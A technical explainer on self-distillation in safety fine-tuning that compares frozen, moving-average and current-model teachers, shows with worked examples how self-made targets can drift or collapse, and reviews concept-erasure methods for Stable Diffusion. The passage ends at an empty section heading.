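# Stability of safety fine-tuning when the model supplies its own training target

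## Where a training target can come from

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a finished AI model so that it stops producing harmful output, such as sexual images, private facts or help with a crime. It needs a training target, which is an output for the model to match. Often a person or a stronger model writes the target. In self-distillation, developers compute it from the model they are training, using an earlier copy, its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the same model given extra instructions.

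Stable Diffusion, an openly released program that turns a text prompt into a picture, shows why a model might supply its own training target. No version existed that could draw everything except nudity. The developers tried to make one, version 2.0, by training from scratch on filtered images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested version 2.0 on a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts, and a nudity detector still flagged 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Their own method starts from the old model instead. Stable Diffusion begins with random noise and removes it in steps, predicting at each step which part of the picture is noise. The researchers ran an untouched copy twice, once with the unwanted concept as the prompt and once with no prompt, and took the difference between the two predictions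 as the direction in which the concept pulls the picture. The training target is the no-prompt prediction, shifted in the opposite direction.

A developer whose chatbot gives harmful help has no perfectly safe version of it to use as a training target. However, the chatbot will often refuse a request when an instruction in its prompt warns it about that request. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the instructed model's behaviour as the target for training the same model without the instruction.

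### Student, teacher and loss

The student is the copy whose weights change, and the teacher is the model whose outputs serve as the target. At each training step, a formula called the loss measures the gap between their outputs as a single number. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the student's weights, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

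A language model computes raw scores called logits and converts them into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematical reasoning, gives the gradient of a common loss. For each token's logit, the gradient is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's, so training raises the logits of tokens that the student gives a lower probability than the teacher does, and lowers the logits of those it gives a higher one. The gradient is zero when the probabilities are equal, so a teacher with the same weights and input as the student provides no training signal. To provide one, the teacher needs older weights, a different prompt, or an edited output.

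Suppose the student's output s(θ) and the target t(θ) are both computed from the same weights θ, and the loss is (s − t)². Training is meant to reduce this loss by moving s towards t, but it can also do so by moving t towards s. A stop-gradient rules out this shortcut by treating t as a constant when computing the gradient, which becomes 2(s − t)·s′(θ) instead of 2(s − t)·(s′(θ) − t′(θ)).

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained an image model to give matching outputs for two altered versions of one photograph. One output served as the target for the other, and a stop-gradient held it fixed within each training step. Without the stop-gradient, the outputs became the same for every image, and accuracy on a later classification test fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance. Accuracy was also 0.1% when the stop-gradient was kept but a small extra network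 was removed from the side trained to match the target. Even with a stop-gradient, the target can drift over many steps because it is computed from weights that change after each one.

### Four sources

A frozen teacher is a copy of the model that developers save before the edit and never update. Gandikota and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both use one. *UNDIAL* (2024) applies the idea to unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The method takes the original model's logits on a passage it should forget, subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of the actual next token, and trains the student to match the resulting distribution, which stays the same throughout training.

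A current-model teacher always has the student's latest weights. *Unilogit* (2025) also edits predictions to unlearn, but recomputes them from the current weights. It sets the probability of the token to be forgotten to one divided by the vocabulary size, as in a uniform guess. The argument is that the perfect target would be the output of a model retrained without the data, and that a student that has partly forgotten the data approximates that model better than the original model does. That is plausible as long as each update brings the student closer to the retrained model, but an update that does not will carry its error into the next target.

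An EMA teacher falls between these. Its weights are an exponential moving average of the student's weights over training, so it lags behind the student. Developers can also use a periodic refresh, in which they copy the student's weights into the teacher and freeze it until the next copy.

The remaining source is an external reference, which does not come from the model being edited. Human-written text is one example, and the retrained model that *Unilogit* treats as ideal would be another. In the chatbot case, Fu and colleagues compare their method with SafeChain, which trains on safe answers written by a separate model with 70 billion parameters. Changes in the student cannot alter such a target, but the target may differ greatly from how the student normally writes.

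### How long a moving average remembers

After each training step, the EMA teacher's weights θ_T move a little towards the student's weights θ_S:

θ_T ← mθ_T + (1 − m)θ_S

The number m is the share that the teacher keeps at each step. With m = 1 the teacher stays frozen, and with m = 0 it is the current model. For values in between, the influence of any earlier set of weights is multiplied by m at every step, so it halves after log(0.5)/log(m) steps. When m is close to 1, small changes in m make a large difference to this half-life. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists it as 6.6 steps for m = 0.9, 69 for 0.99 and about 693 for 0.999.

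How much of the original model an EMA teacher retains depends on the length of the run as well as on m. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tune for 1,000 steps. After that many steps, the original weights would make up 37% of the teacher's average with m = 0.999 (0.999 to the power 1,000), but only about 0.004% with m = 0.99. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) treats this remainder as a nuisance, because training from scratch begins with meaningless weights. Safety fine-tuning starts from a working model, so a slow EMA teacher partly preserves that model, as a frozen teacher would, and this may be what the developer wants.

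Papers define α differently, which can reverse the meaning of a result. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), who introduced the EMA teacher in *Mean teachers are better role models*, use α for the share of the teacher's weights kept at each step. They set it to 0.99 early in training, while the student improves quickly, and then to 0.999. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), who teach language models new skills and facts rather than safety in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use α for the update rate, 1 − m. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) does the same, with values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, which correspond to half-lives of roughly 69, 34 and 14 steps. Setting α = 0 therefore freezes the teacher in the multilingual paper but makes it a copy of the current model in Tarvainen and Valpola's. Fu and colleagues also use an α, set to 0.5, but it is unrelated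 to averaging weights.

### Weights, samples and context

Self-training involves three separate choices: which weights compute the target, what produces the text or images that the student trains on, and what the teacher has in its input that the student lacks. Papers and their readers often confuse these choices. In *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) call an EMA copy of Stable Diffusion the teacher, but the target in their loss comes from the student's current weights, behind a stop-gradient. The EMA copy generates the partly denoised images used for training, and it is the model they keep at the end.

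Training is on-policy when the student generates the samples during training, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. *On-Policy Distillation*, an introduction to the technique by the AI company Thinking Machines, likens off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. A language model trained off-policy can make an early mistake that its teacher never made and then have to continue from text unlike anything it trained on. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher only supplies its own next-token probabilities at each point in the student's text.

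In *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the model writes all the answers once, before training, with a refusal instruction in front of the harmful requests. A separate safety classifier then discards the unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest. Fu and colleagues also use a frozen copy under a safety instruction, and the main difference is who writes the samples. In on-policy training, the student writes the texts for which the frozen teacher provides targets, so the targets change during training even though the teacher doesn't. In *ThinkSafe*, both the teacher and the texts stay fixed.

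Extra material in the teacher's input is called privileged context, or privileged information. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) takes the term from work by Vapnik and Vashist in 2009, and contrasts teachers that have this material with teachers that see the same input as the student but are stronger models. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes a related technique, context distillation, which trains into the weights a behaviour that used to require a prompt. That is most of the appeal for safety, since the finished chatbot refuses without the instruction. In mathematics the privileged context can be a correct solution. Fu and colleagues point out that safety has no equivalent, so a safety instruction helps only if it brings out caution that the model already has.

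The choices combine freely, as a few methods show:

| Method | Weights behind the target | Source of the samples | Difference in the teacher's input or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Frozen original | Student | Predictions with and without the concept, combined |
| Kim and colleagues | Current student | EMA copy | Empty prompt, while the student gets the concept |
| *UNDIAL* | Frozen original | Text to be forgotten | Edited logits |
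| *Unilogit* | Current student | Text to be forgotten | Edited probabilities |
| Lee and colleagues | Frozen original | Frozen original | Refusal instruction on harmful requests |
| Fu and colleagues | Frozen original | Student | Safety instruction on harmful requests, helpfulness instruction on harmless ones |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | EMA, by default | Student | A worked example |

In Kim and colleagues' method, the teacher's input contains less information than the student's, which reverses the usual arrangement. Robert and Qader add that developers can vary the context during training, and that this is independent of updating the teacher's weights, though people often conflate the two by using terms loosely.

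### Measuring the gap

For language models the loss is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero when the two agree, and it gives different answers in the two directions. Suppose a chatbot can do only two things with a harmful request. The teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, while the student is at 0.5 for each. With natural logarithms:

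- Forward KL, teacher first: 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64
- Reverse KL, student first: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

Reverse KL is larger because it weights each outcome by how often the student picks it, and this student often does something the teacher almost never does. If the teacher is instead evenly split and the student refuses 99% of the time, the two values swap. Forward KL is then larger, because the student almost never does something the teacher does half the time. Forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover the teacher's whole range of behaviour, while reverse KL lets it settle on one favoured behaviour. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters when the student cannot do so or training stops before it does.

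*PolicyAlign* (2026), a method for training written safety policies into a language model, uses reverse KL on the grounds that safety requires only keeping probability away from answers that break the policy, not covering every answer the teacher might give. Fu and colleagues write their loss as forward KL but train with an even mixture of forward and reverse KL (α = 0.5). Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. The choice of direction does not depend on where the samples come from. Ordinary fine-tuning on finished answers amounts to forward KL, according to Thinking Machines, but one can also compute forward KL token by token on the student's own text.

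Image generators mostly use the squared distance between two noise predictions instead. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that minimising this distance is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence between the corresponding image distributions.

### Why use a self-made target

One reason to have the model supply its own training target is convenience. Gandikota and colleagues need a short description of the concept but no images, and Fu and colleagues need requests labelled harmful or harmless but no model answers. Neither method needs a stronger model, which would be expensive to run alongside the student and might not exist for the most capable systems.

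The other reason is that a model's own outputs resemble what it already does, so training on them should disturb less of its other behaviour. Lee and colleagues make this precise by taking the original model's distribution of answers to a request, removing those a safety filter rejects, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Among all distributions that contain only accepted answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, equal to −log(a), where a is the share of answers the filter accepts. The divergence is 0.22 if the filter accepts 80% of answers and 3.0 if it accepts 5%, as might happen with a harmful request. A stronger model's accepted answers diverge further from the original model if their distribution differs from this one.

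The refusal instruction in *ThinkSafe* shifts the answers away from the optimum, so the advantage over an outside teacher holds only when that shift is small enough. Lee and colleagues also say that closeness to the original model does not by itself determine how well the trained model performs.

Tarvainen and Valpola warned that the targets a model generates for itself may well be wrong, and that giving them too much weight prevents the model from learning anything new. They called this confirmation bias. Their image classifiers also had some human labels to help correct such errors. *ThinkSafe* gets a little of this correction from a safety classifier, which rejects bad answers before training starts. Fu and colleagues' training loss contains no such check, so the student learns the instructed copy's mistakes along with everything else.

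## Why a moving target can drift, with a worked example

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to comply less often with harmful requests, and represents its tendency to comply as a single number. This number is s for the student and t for the teacher, and both start at 0. A real network has billions of weights and many behaviours that affect one another, but we can work through this simplified example by hand.

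At each training step the student moves a fraction η of the way towards its target, and the teacher moves a fraction 1 − m of the way towards the student:

s ← s + η(target − s)

t ← t + (1 − m)(s − t)

Both moves use the values from the start of the step. As before, m is the share of its own weights that the teacher keeps.

The developer can set an absolute target, which is a fixed value such as −1, or a relative target, which is a set distance from the teacher, such as t − 1 (one unit below the teacher). The two targets are identical at the first step, when t = 0, and stay identical if the teacher is frozen. In that case, with η = 0.1, the student closes a tenth of the remaining distance at every step and converges to −1.

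### A thousand steps with a relative target

If the teacher follows the student, a relative target moves too. Let g be the student's lead over the teacher, t − s. The student moves down by η(1 − g) per step and the teacher by (1 − m)g. At first g is 0, so only the student moves. The lead then grows until the two speeds are equal:

η(1 − g) = (1 − m)g, so g = η/(η + 1 − m)

From then on, both move down at the same rate:

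drift per step = (1 − m)g = (1 − m)η/(η + 1 − m)

For η = 0.1 and m = 0.99, this speed is 0.001/0.11, or about 0.009, and the pair reaches it within about 40 steps. With a current-model teacher, the target is always s − 1, so the student moves by η = 0.1 at every step and never gets closer to it.

| Teacher | Drift per step | Teacher after 1,000 steps | Student after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
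| Frozen | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| EMA, m = 0.999 | 0.00099 | −0.98 | −1.97 |
| EMA, m = 0.99 | 0.0091 | −9.0 | −9.9 |
| Periodic refresh every 100 steps | 0.01 on average | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Current model | 0.1 | −100 | −100 |

With the absolute target, the student ends at −1 in every row.

Slow averaging delays the drift but does not stop it. After 10,000 steps, the student with m = 0.999 would be near −11. Freezing the teacher between refreshes doesn't stop it either, because each refresh moves the starting point for the next unit of descent.

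Let s be the change in the log-odds of complying, where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of compliance to refusal. Suppose the whole shift spreads to a harmless request that the original chatbot answers 99.9% of the time. The student with the frozen teacher would still answer it 99.7% of the time, but the student with m = 0.99 would answer it about 5% of the time, which is severe over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The drawback of the frozen teacher is that its student would still answer some harmful requests. If the original answered one half the time, the student would answer it 27% of the time.

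### Which real targets are relative

An edit can be relative or absolute whether the teacher is the frozen original or the current model. *UNDIAL* makes a relative edit by subtracting a fixed amount, but it always starts from the frozen original, so the reductions do not accumulate. *Unilogit* uses the current model but gives the forgotten token a fixed probability, which is an absolute target. The other tokens have no fixed target, so their probabilities can still drift.

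Many real targets lie in between, because the shift fades as the student improves. Shenfeld and colleagues show that their method is equivalent to rewarding each answer by its log probability with a worked example in the prompt, minus its log probability without one. The second term comes from the current model, so the reward is relative to that model. But the example also contains the solution. On a test of choosing software tools, their starting model solved 42% of tasks alone and 100% with the example. Once the student solves nearly all of them alone, the example can help only a little.

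In the one-number model, suppose the right answer is −1 and the target lies halfway between the teacher and −1, so the shift shrinks as the teacher gets closer. A frozen teacher at 0 gives a target of −0.5, and the student stops there. Any teacher that follows the student eventually brings it to −1. Updating the teacher therefore helps when the shift shrinks near the right answer and does harm when the shift stays the same size. A general instruction to be cautious contains no correct solution, so a developer cannot assume its effect will fade at the right point.

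*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a shift that does not fade, though in training for mathematics rather than safety. The teacher sees a correct solution, so it hesitates less than the student. Training makes the student more confident, and a teacher built from that student is more confident still. When the teacher was updated at a rate of 0.05 (m = 0.95), answers became shorter and performance fell further than with a frozen teacher. This feedback loop is the paper's interpretation of a comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model. A separate experiment supports part of it, since penalising words of hesitation directly, without a teacher, also shortened answers and lowered performance. Training with the frozen teacher lowered performance too, so fixing the target limits the harm from a bad shift but does not remove it.

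A developer who watches only the loss could miss this drift. In the example with m = 0.99, the student's distance from its target settles at 0.09. Between steps 200 and 1,000 the loss is flat, as it would be in a finished run, while the model moves by more than seven units. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) derives a general bound on the gap between student and teacher. If training removes a fixed fraction of the gap at each step and the teacher's movement adds a constant amount, the bound levels off at that amount divided by the fraction, which the paper calls a tracking floor. It also points out that fast convergence guarantees only that the student copies the teacher faithfully, whether or not the teacher is correct. Detecting drift requires comparing the model with something that does not move, such as the original model or a fixed test.

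### Errors that nothing pulls back

A target can drift even without a built-in shift. Each training step uses a small random sample of data, so it pushes the student slightly off course. Suppose these errors average zero and have a typical size of 0.01. A frozen target pulls the student back after each error, so the student typically stays within about 0.02 of the target, however long training lasts. If the target just repeats the student's current output, nothing pulls the student back. The errors then add up as a random walk, and the student's typical distance from its starting point is 0.3 after 1,000 steps and 1 after 10,000.

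An EMA teacher corrects most of each error, but the rest is permanent. After a single push, the student and teacher converge to a point that retains a fraction (1 − m)/(η + 1 − m) of the push, which is one eleventh for m = 0.99 and about one hundredth for m = 0.999. A relative target causes steady drift because it pushes by η at every step and, for m = 0.99, one eleventh of each push remains.

*It Takes Two* (2026), on training language models to respect privacy, avoids using the current model as the teacher because the target then moves with the student and can reinforce temporary errors. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, extend the argument to EMA teachers, which they say accumulate the student's drift over long runs. In the one-number model, they are right about relative targets and about random errors, but an absolute target removes both problems. The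 collapses they measured came from training models to answer science questions, where a wrong target can feed back through much more than one number. Successive models trained on their own generated text can also lose rare outputs, which is called model collapse.

### Mean Teacher: labels hold the loop in place

Researchers ran into these problems in image recognition years before they applied self-distillation to chatbots. Tarvainen and Valpola designed Mean Teacher for data with few human labels. The student learns to classify the labelled pictures. On all pictures, it also learns to match the predictions of an EMA copy of itself, which sees the same pictures with different random distortions.

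In a test on photographs of house numbers, with labels for 250 of 73,257 images, the error rate was 4.35% when the averaged weights supplied the target, 9.69% when the current weights did, and 27.77% when the model trained on the labelled images alone. With every image labelled, both kinds of target gave 2.50%. The averaged weights helped because they were usually more accurate than the current ones, so the student learned from a slightly better version of itself, and its progress then improved the average.

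Labels act as an absolute target, and even a small weight on that target stops the drift, though possibly far from where the developer wanted. In the one-number model, if "reach −1" has weight w and "one unit below the teacher" has weight 1 − w, every moving teacher comes to rest at −1/w. The student therefore stops at −2 if the weights are equal and at −10 if w is 0.1.

Mean Teacher's success transfers to safety only where something similar to those labels exists. Developers often have a retain set, data on which behaviour should stay the same, but this anchors the behaviour they want to keep and may do little to anchor the behaviour they are changing. Mean Teacher also had no deliberate shift, because its teacher and student were supposed to give the same answer to a distorted photograph. A safety teacher has to differ from the student to be useful.

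### BYOL and SimSiam: collapse without labels

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) removed the labels. Its system, BYOL, learns a numerical description of each image. The student receives one altered version of a photograph and predicts the teacher's description of another version of the same photograph. It does this through a small extra network, the predictor, which the teacher lacks. Giving every image the same description would minimize the loss, but the descriptions would be useless. This failure is different from drift, and the one-number model cannot represent it because that model has no separate inputs that could be given the same description.

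To measure quality, they trained a simple classifier on the finished descriptions, using a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, where chance is 0.1%:

| Teacher in BYOL | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 18.8% |
| EMA, m = 0.999 | 69.8% |
| EMA, m = 0.99 | 72.5% |
| EMA, m = 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Current model | 0.3% |

BYOL's results don't show that a moderately slow average is best everywhere, because its frozen teacher was an untrained network that scored 1.4% by itself. In safety fine-tuning, the frozen teacher is a finished model whose abilities the developer mostly wants to keep, so freezing it does far less harm and letting it move puts more at risk.

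Whether the current-model teacher failed also depended on other parts of the system. SimSiam, the image model that Chen and He trained with a stop-gradient, is essentially BYOL without the moving average, and it did not collapse. Grill and colleagues reached 66.5% accuracy without an averaged teacher by raising the predictor's learning rate. They suggest that averaging mainly helps by changing the target slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. With an averaged teacher but no predictor, accuracy collapsed to 0.2%, so averaging was neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent collapse.

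Without a stop-gradient, SimSiam collapsed and its loss immediately reached the lowest possible value, so the run with the best loss produced a useless model. Chen and He also explain why a stop-gradient does not prevent collapse without the predictor. Each of the two outputs serves in turn as the target for the other, so blocking the gradient through the target halves the overall gradient but leaves its direction unchanged, and the student still moves toward the same constant output.

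*Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) reduced the interaction of averaging, stop-gradient and predictor to a system of three equations that predicted many of the earlier experimental results. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) showed that these remedies have limits, since small networks trained on large datasets are still likely to collapse, even with a stop-gradient. Collapse can also come late. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), a small classifier of handwritten digits trained normally at first with or without a stop-gradient. The version without one later merged its internal representations of the different labels, so a short run would have missed the collapse.

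Robert and Qader argue that the main rules also apply to language models: blocking the gradient into the teacher, moving the teacher slowly, and keeping the teacher and student roles different. They see privileged context as the counterpart of BYOL's predictor, since only the teacher has it. They also note that nobody has tested whether the stop-gradient is enough without averaging in language models, as it is in SimSiam.

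Privileged context is only partly comparable to BYOL's predictor. It keeps the teacher and student from becoming identical, which preserves a training signal, but the lasting difference between them also makes a relative target drift. BYOL's predictor learns along with the student and adapts to the difference, whereas a safety instruction stays in the teacher's prompt and pushes in the same direction throughout training.

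### Repeated self-distillation in theory

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved what happens when self-distillation runs in separate rounds. They fit a curve to labelled points, replace the labels with the curve's predictions, fit a new curve from scratch, and repeat. Each fit selects the simplest curve whose average squared error is within a tolerance ε, where simplicity is judged by some chosen measure such as smoothness. This preference for simple solutions is called regularisation.

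Each curve is a weighted sum of basic shapes. Every round multiplies the weight of shape k by

d_k/(d_k + c)

where d_k is larger for the shapes that regularisation favours, and c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. All these factors are below 1, but the disfavoured shapes shrink fastest. If c stayed at 0.1, a shape with d = 1 would keep 62% of its weight after five rounds, and one with d = 0.1 would keep 3%. In fact c grows as the predictions shrink, which speeds up the loss. Eventually a flat line at zero falls within the tolerance, and the solution collapses to it. If ε were exactly zero, each curve would reproduce its targets perfectly and nothing would change from round to round.

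The paper's example uses 11 noisy points from a sine wave. Self-distillation first improved the fit by smoothing out noise, then flattened the wave, and the solution collapsed after the third round. The paper also reports more than ten rounds with neural networks that classify small photographs. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined.

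The proof assumes squared error, a fixed tolerance, a fresh start in each round and no further use of the original labels. It applies to neural networks only to the extent that very wide ones behave like this kind of curve fitting. Safety fine-tuning usually starts from trained weights, runs once and deliberately edits the target, so the theorem does not predict that a chatbot's answers will shrink to nothing. It is still plausible that repeated imitation strengthens whatever preference the training procedure already has, and that weakly supported behaviour disappears first.

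Keeping the true labels changes the result here too. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, mixed the original labels into the training target at every round. Even after infinitely many rounds, the solution matched that of a single fit with stronger regularisation instead of collapsing to zero. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) studied linear regression with labels in the mixture and found that repeated rounds can bring further gains.

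*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) proves a stronger result for linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A student trained on the best mixture of labels and teacher predictions has lower error than its teacher at almost every penalty strength. If the penalty is already too strong, the best weight on the teacher's predictions is negative, which moves the student away from its teacher, and training on those predictions alone can make the model worse. Choosing the right mixture requires labels, but a developer who wants a model to forget a fact or refuse a request often has no record of what the ideal edited model would output.

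## Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion with a frozen and a self-updating model

Two methods published in 2023 for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion use different training targets. In March, Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which takes its target from a frozen copy of the original model. In July, Kim and colleagues published Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), which takes its target from the model as it changes during training. SDD removed far more nudity than ESD in its developers' first comparison and somewhat more in a 2026 retest, but it is much less clear that the changing target was the reason.

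### One network, two predictions

Developers train a generator like Stable Diffusion by adding random noise to a compressed picture and having the network predict that noise. The network receives the noisy picture z and a caption c, and the loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the prediction ε(z, c).

For a random share of the training pictures, the developers replace the caption with an empty string, written ∅. The same network therefore learns a second prediction, ε(z, ∅), for a picture it knows nothing about. Classifier-free guidance combines the two when the program generates a picture:

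guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + α[ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

The difference in brackets is how the prompt changes the prediction, and the guidance scale α multiplies that change. At α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary captioned prediction. A common setting is 7.5, which makes pictures follow their prompts much more closely.

The formula suggests a simple way to erase a concept. If the network makes the same prediction for "nudity" as for an empty prompt, the bracket is zero, and the word has no effect at any guidance scale. However, every picture starts from the empty-prompt prediction, so damage to it spreads to unrelated prompts.

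### ESD: a frozen copy and a push away

Gandikota and colleagues want the new model to produce a picture x with a probability proportional to

P\*(x) / P\*(c|x)^η

where P\*(x) is the original model's probability of producing x, P\*(c|x) is how strongly the original associates x with the unwanted concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, P\*(c|x) is proportional to P\*(x|c)/P\*(x), so its logarithm is a difference between a captioned and an uncaptioned term. A noise prediction is, up to scale, a gradient of such a logarithm. The formula therefore becomes a target for the student's prediction:

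target = ε\*(z, ∅) − η[ε\*(z, c) − ε\*(z, ∅)]

The asterisk marks the frozen original model. At each of 1,000 training steps, the student partly denoises a random starting point with "nudity" as its prompt. The frozen model then makes its two predictions for the result, and training moves the student's prediction for "nudity" towards the target.

When someone uses the trained model, the program applies guidance again, on top of the push that training built in. If the student matches its target perfectly and its empty-prompt prediction has not changed, the bracket in the guidance formula is −η times its value in the original model. With η = 3 and α = 7.5, the word "nudity" pushes the picture away from nudity by 22.5 times the original difference.

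A stronger push (a larger η) removes more nudity but also makes the model worse at drawing ordinary objects. On the 4,703 risky prompts, the number of images flagged for nudity fell from 796 to 134 with η = 1, a reduction of 83%, compared with 88% for η = 3 and 92% for η = 10. A classifier's accuracy on the edited models' pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34% respectively.

The result also depends on which layers the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, and ESD-u changes the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because a model can draw nudity even when the prompt never mentions it. With η = 3, their classifiers classified 12% of ESD-u's images for sexual prompts as inappropriate, compared with 23% for ESD-x and 35% for the original model.

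### SDD, line by line

SDD drops the push. Its loss is

‖ε_θ(z, "nudity") − sg(ε_θ(z, ∅))‖²

where θ stands for the student's current weights and sg for a stop-gradient. The student learns to treat the word "nudity" as if it were no prompt at all. Kim and colleagues preferred this to naming a replacement (an anchor concept, in the language of other methods) because it is unclear what should replace nudity. The algorithm runs as follows:

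1. Make two copies of the original model. One is the student, θ, and the other, θ\*, will hold a moving average of the student's weights.
2. Draw random noise and a random stopping point.
3. Let θ\* remove noise, with "nudity" as the prompt and guidance switched on, until it reaches the stopping point. The half-finished picture is z.
4. Give z to the student twice, once with an empty prompt and once with "nudity".
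5. Compute the squared difference between the two predictions. Treat the empty-prompt prediction as a constant and update the student to reduce the difference.
6. Move the average slightly towards the student: θ\* ← 0.999θ\* + 0.001θ.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until training has run for 1,500 steps, then discard the student and release θ\*.

Both predictions in step 5 come from the student, so SDD's teacher is the current model. A year later, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) instead credited θ\* with giving the student "appropriate targets for conditional noise predictions" in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*.

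The average may matter more as the source of the half-finished training images. In ESD, the student generates its own training images, so once it stops producing nudity, it has few examples left to learn from. SDD's average lags behind the student and keeps supplying them. Kim and colleagues found that the student had removed the concept within 500 steps, but they trained for longer so that the average would keep producing examples to correct.

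### How the empty-prompt prediction can move

The empty-prompt prediction can change during training despite the stop-gradient. Both predictions come from the same weights, and even an empty prompt passes through the cross-attention layers that SDD trains, so an update meant to change one prediction can also change the other.

The possible size of this effect is easier to see if each prediction is a single number, with the empty-prompt prediction starting at 0 and the "nudity" prediction at 1. Each update moves the "nudity" prediction part of the way towards its target and shifts the empty-prompt prediction in the same direction by a fraction ρ of that distance. In SDD, the gap between them therefore shrinks by only 1 − ρ times each move, so the "nudity" prediction travels 1/(1 − ρ) in total and both predictions end at −ρ/(1 − ρ). With ESD's frozen target, the "nudity" prediction travels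 1 + η and stops, by which point the student's empty-prompt prediction has moved to −(1 + η)ρ.

| Share of each move that carries over, ρ | SDD | Frozen empty-prompt target (η = 0) | ESD with η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −0.9 | −3.6 |

*Final position of the student's empty-prompt prediction, which started at 0.*

SDD's target has no constant shift built in, so training stops moving it once the two predictions agree, whereas the relative targets in the previous section drift forever. But the predictions can agree far from where they began, and the loss would be just as low there. A network that predicted zero noise for every prompt would have a perfect SDD loss, while ESD's loss requires the student to match a working model on one prompt. However, ESD's extra push moves its student further, so in this example ESD disturbs the empty-prompt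 prediction more than SDD does unless ρ exceeds 0.75.

*All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) made the same point about shared weights and added a second loss to address it. This loss penalises the squared difference between the student's empty-prompt prediction and that of a frozen copy, which gives the empty-prompt prediction a fixed target. Hong, Lee and Woo generated 1,000 objects before and after the edit to measure how much each method altered unrelated pictures, and compared the layouts on a scale where 1 means identical. Their method scored 0.762, SDD 0.309 and ESD 0.231.

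The penalty came with weaker erasure. Their nudity score fell from 0.69 only to 0.33, while SDD reached 0.05 and ESD 0.04. The penalty may not account for the whole difference, because their method also trains for just 200 steps and steers towards named replacements such as "bikini" and "pants". But when they varied the penalty's weight, a stronger penalty preserved more and erased less.

ESD's low layout score shows that freezing the target does not keep the rest of the model from changing, because the loss covers only the erased concept. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object one at a time, a classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) reports similar damage with ESD-x, along with incomplete removal. Recognition of neighbouring objects that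 should have survived fell from 80.6% to 69.9%, while related expressions for the erased object still produced it 39.9% of the time.

### How much of the original SDD releases

After 1,500 steps at m = 0.999, the original weights still make up about 22% (0.999^1500) of the average that SDD releases. The student's weights from the first 500 steps, while the learning rate was still rising, contribute another 14%. For a quicker run, Kim and colleagues suggest 1,000 steps at m = 0.998, which leaves about 14% of the original. ESD releases the student's last weights without averaging.

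These percentages apply to the model's weights, and a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. The released model, for example, draws nudity far less than 22% as often as the original. Still, mixing in the original's weights is a plausible reason why SDD keeps more of the original's abilities than its student does.

Pictures from the same run support this. After SDD erased Van Gogh's style, the student produced photographs when prompted for his sunflowers, while the average still produced paintings, though not in his style. When SDD erased Thomas Kinkade's style, the student lost it within 300 steps but drifted far from the original picture as training continued. The average took around 1,000 steps and kept the countryside described in the prompt. The two models share a target and a training run, so these pictures are better evidence about averaging than any comparison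 with ESD. However, the average always lags behind the student, so some of its advantage may come from having changed less. A fairer test would compare the two at equal levels of erasure.

### The 2023 comparison and its correction

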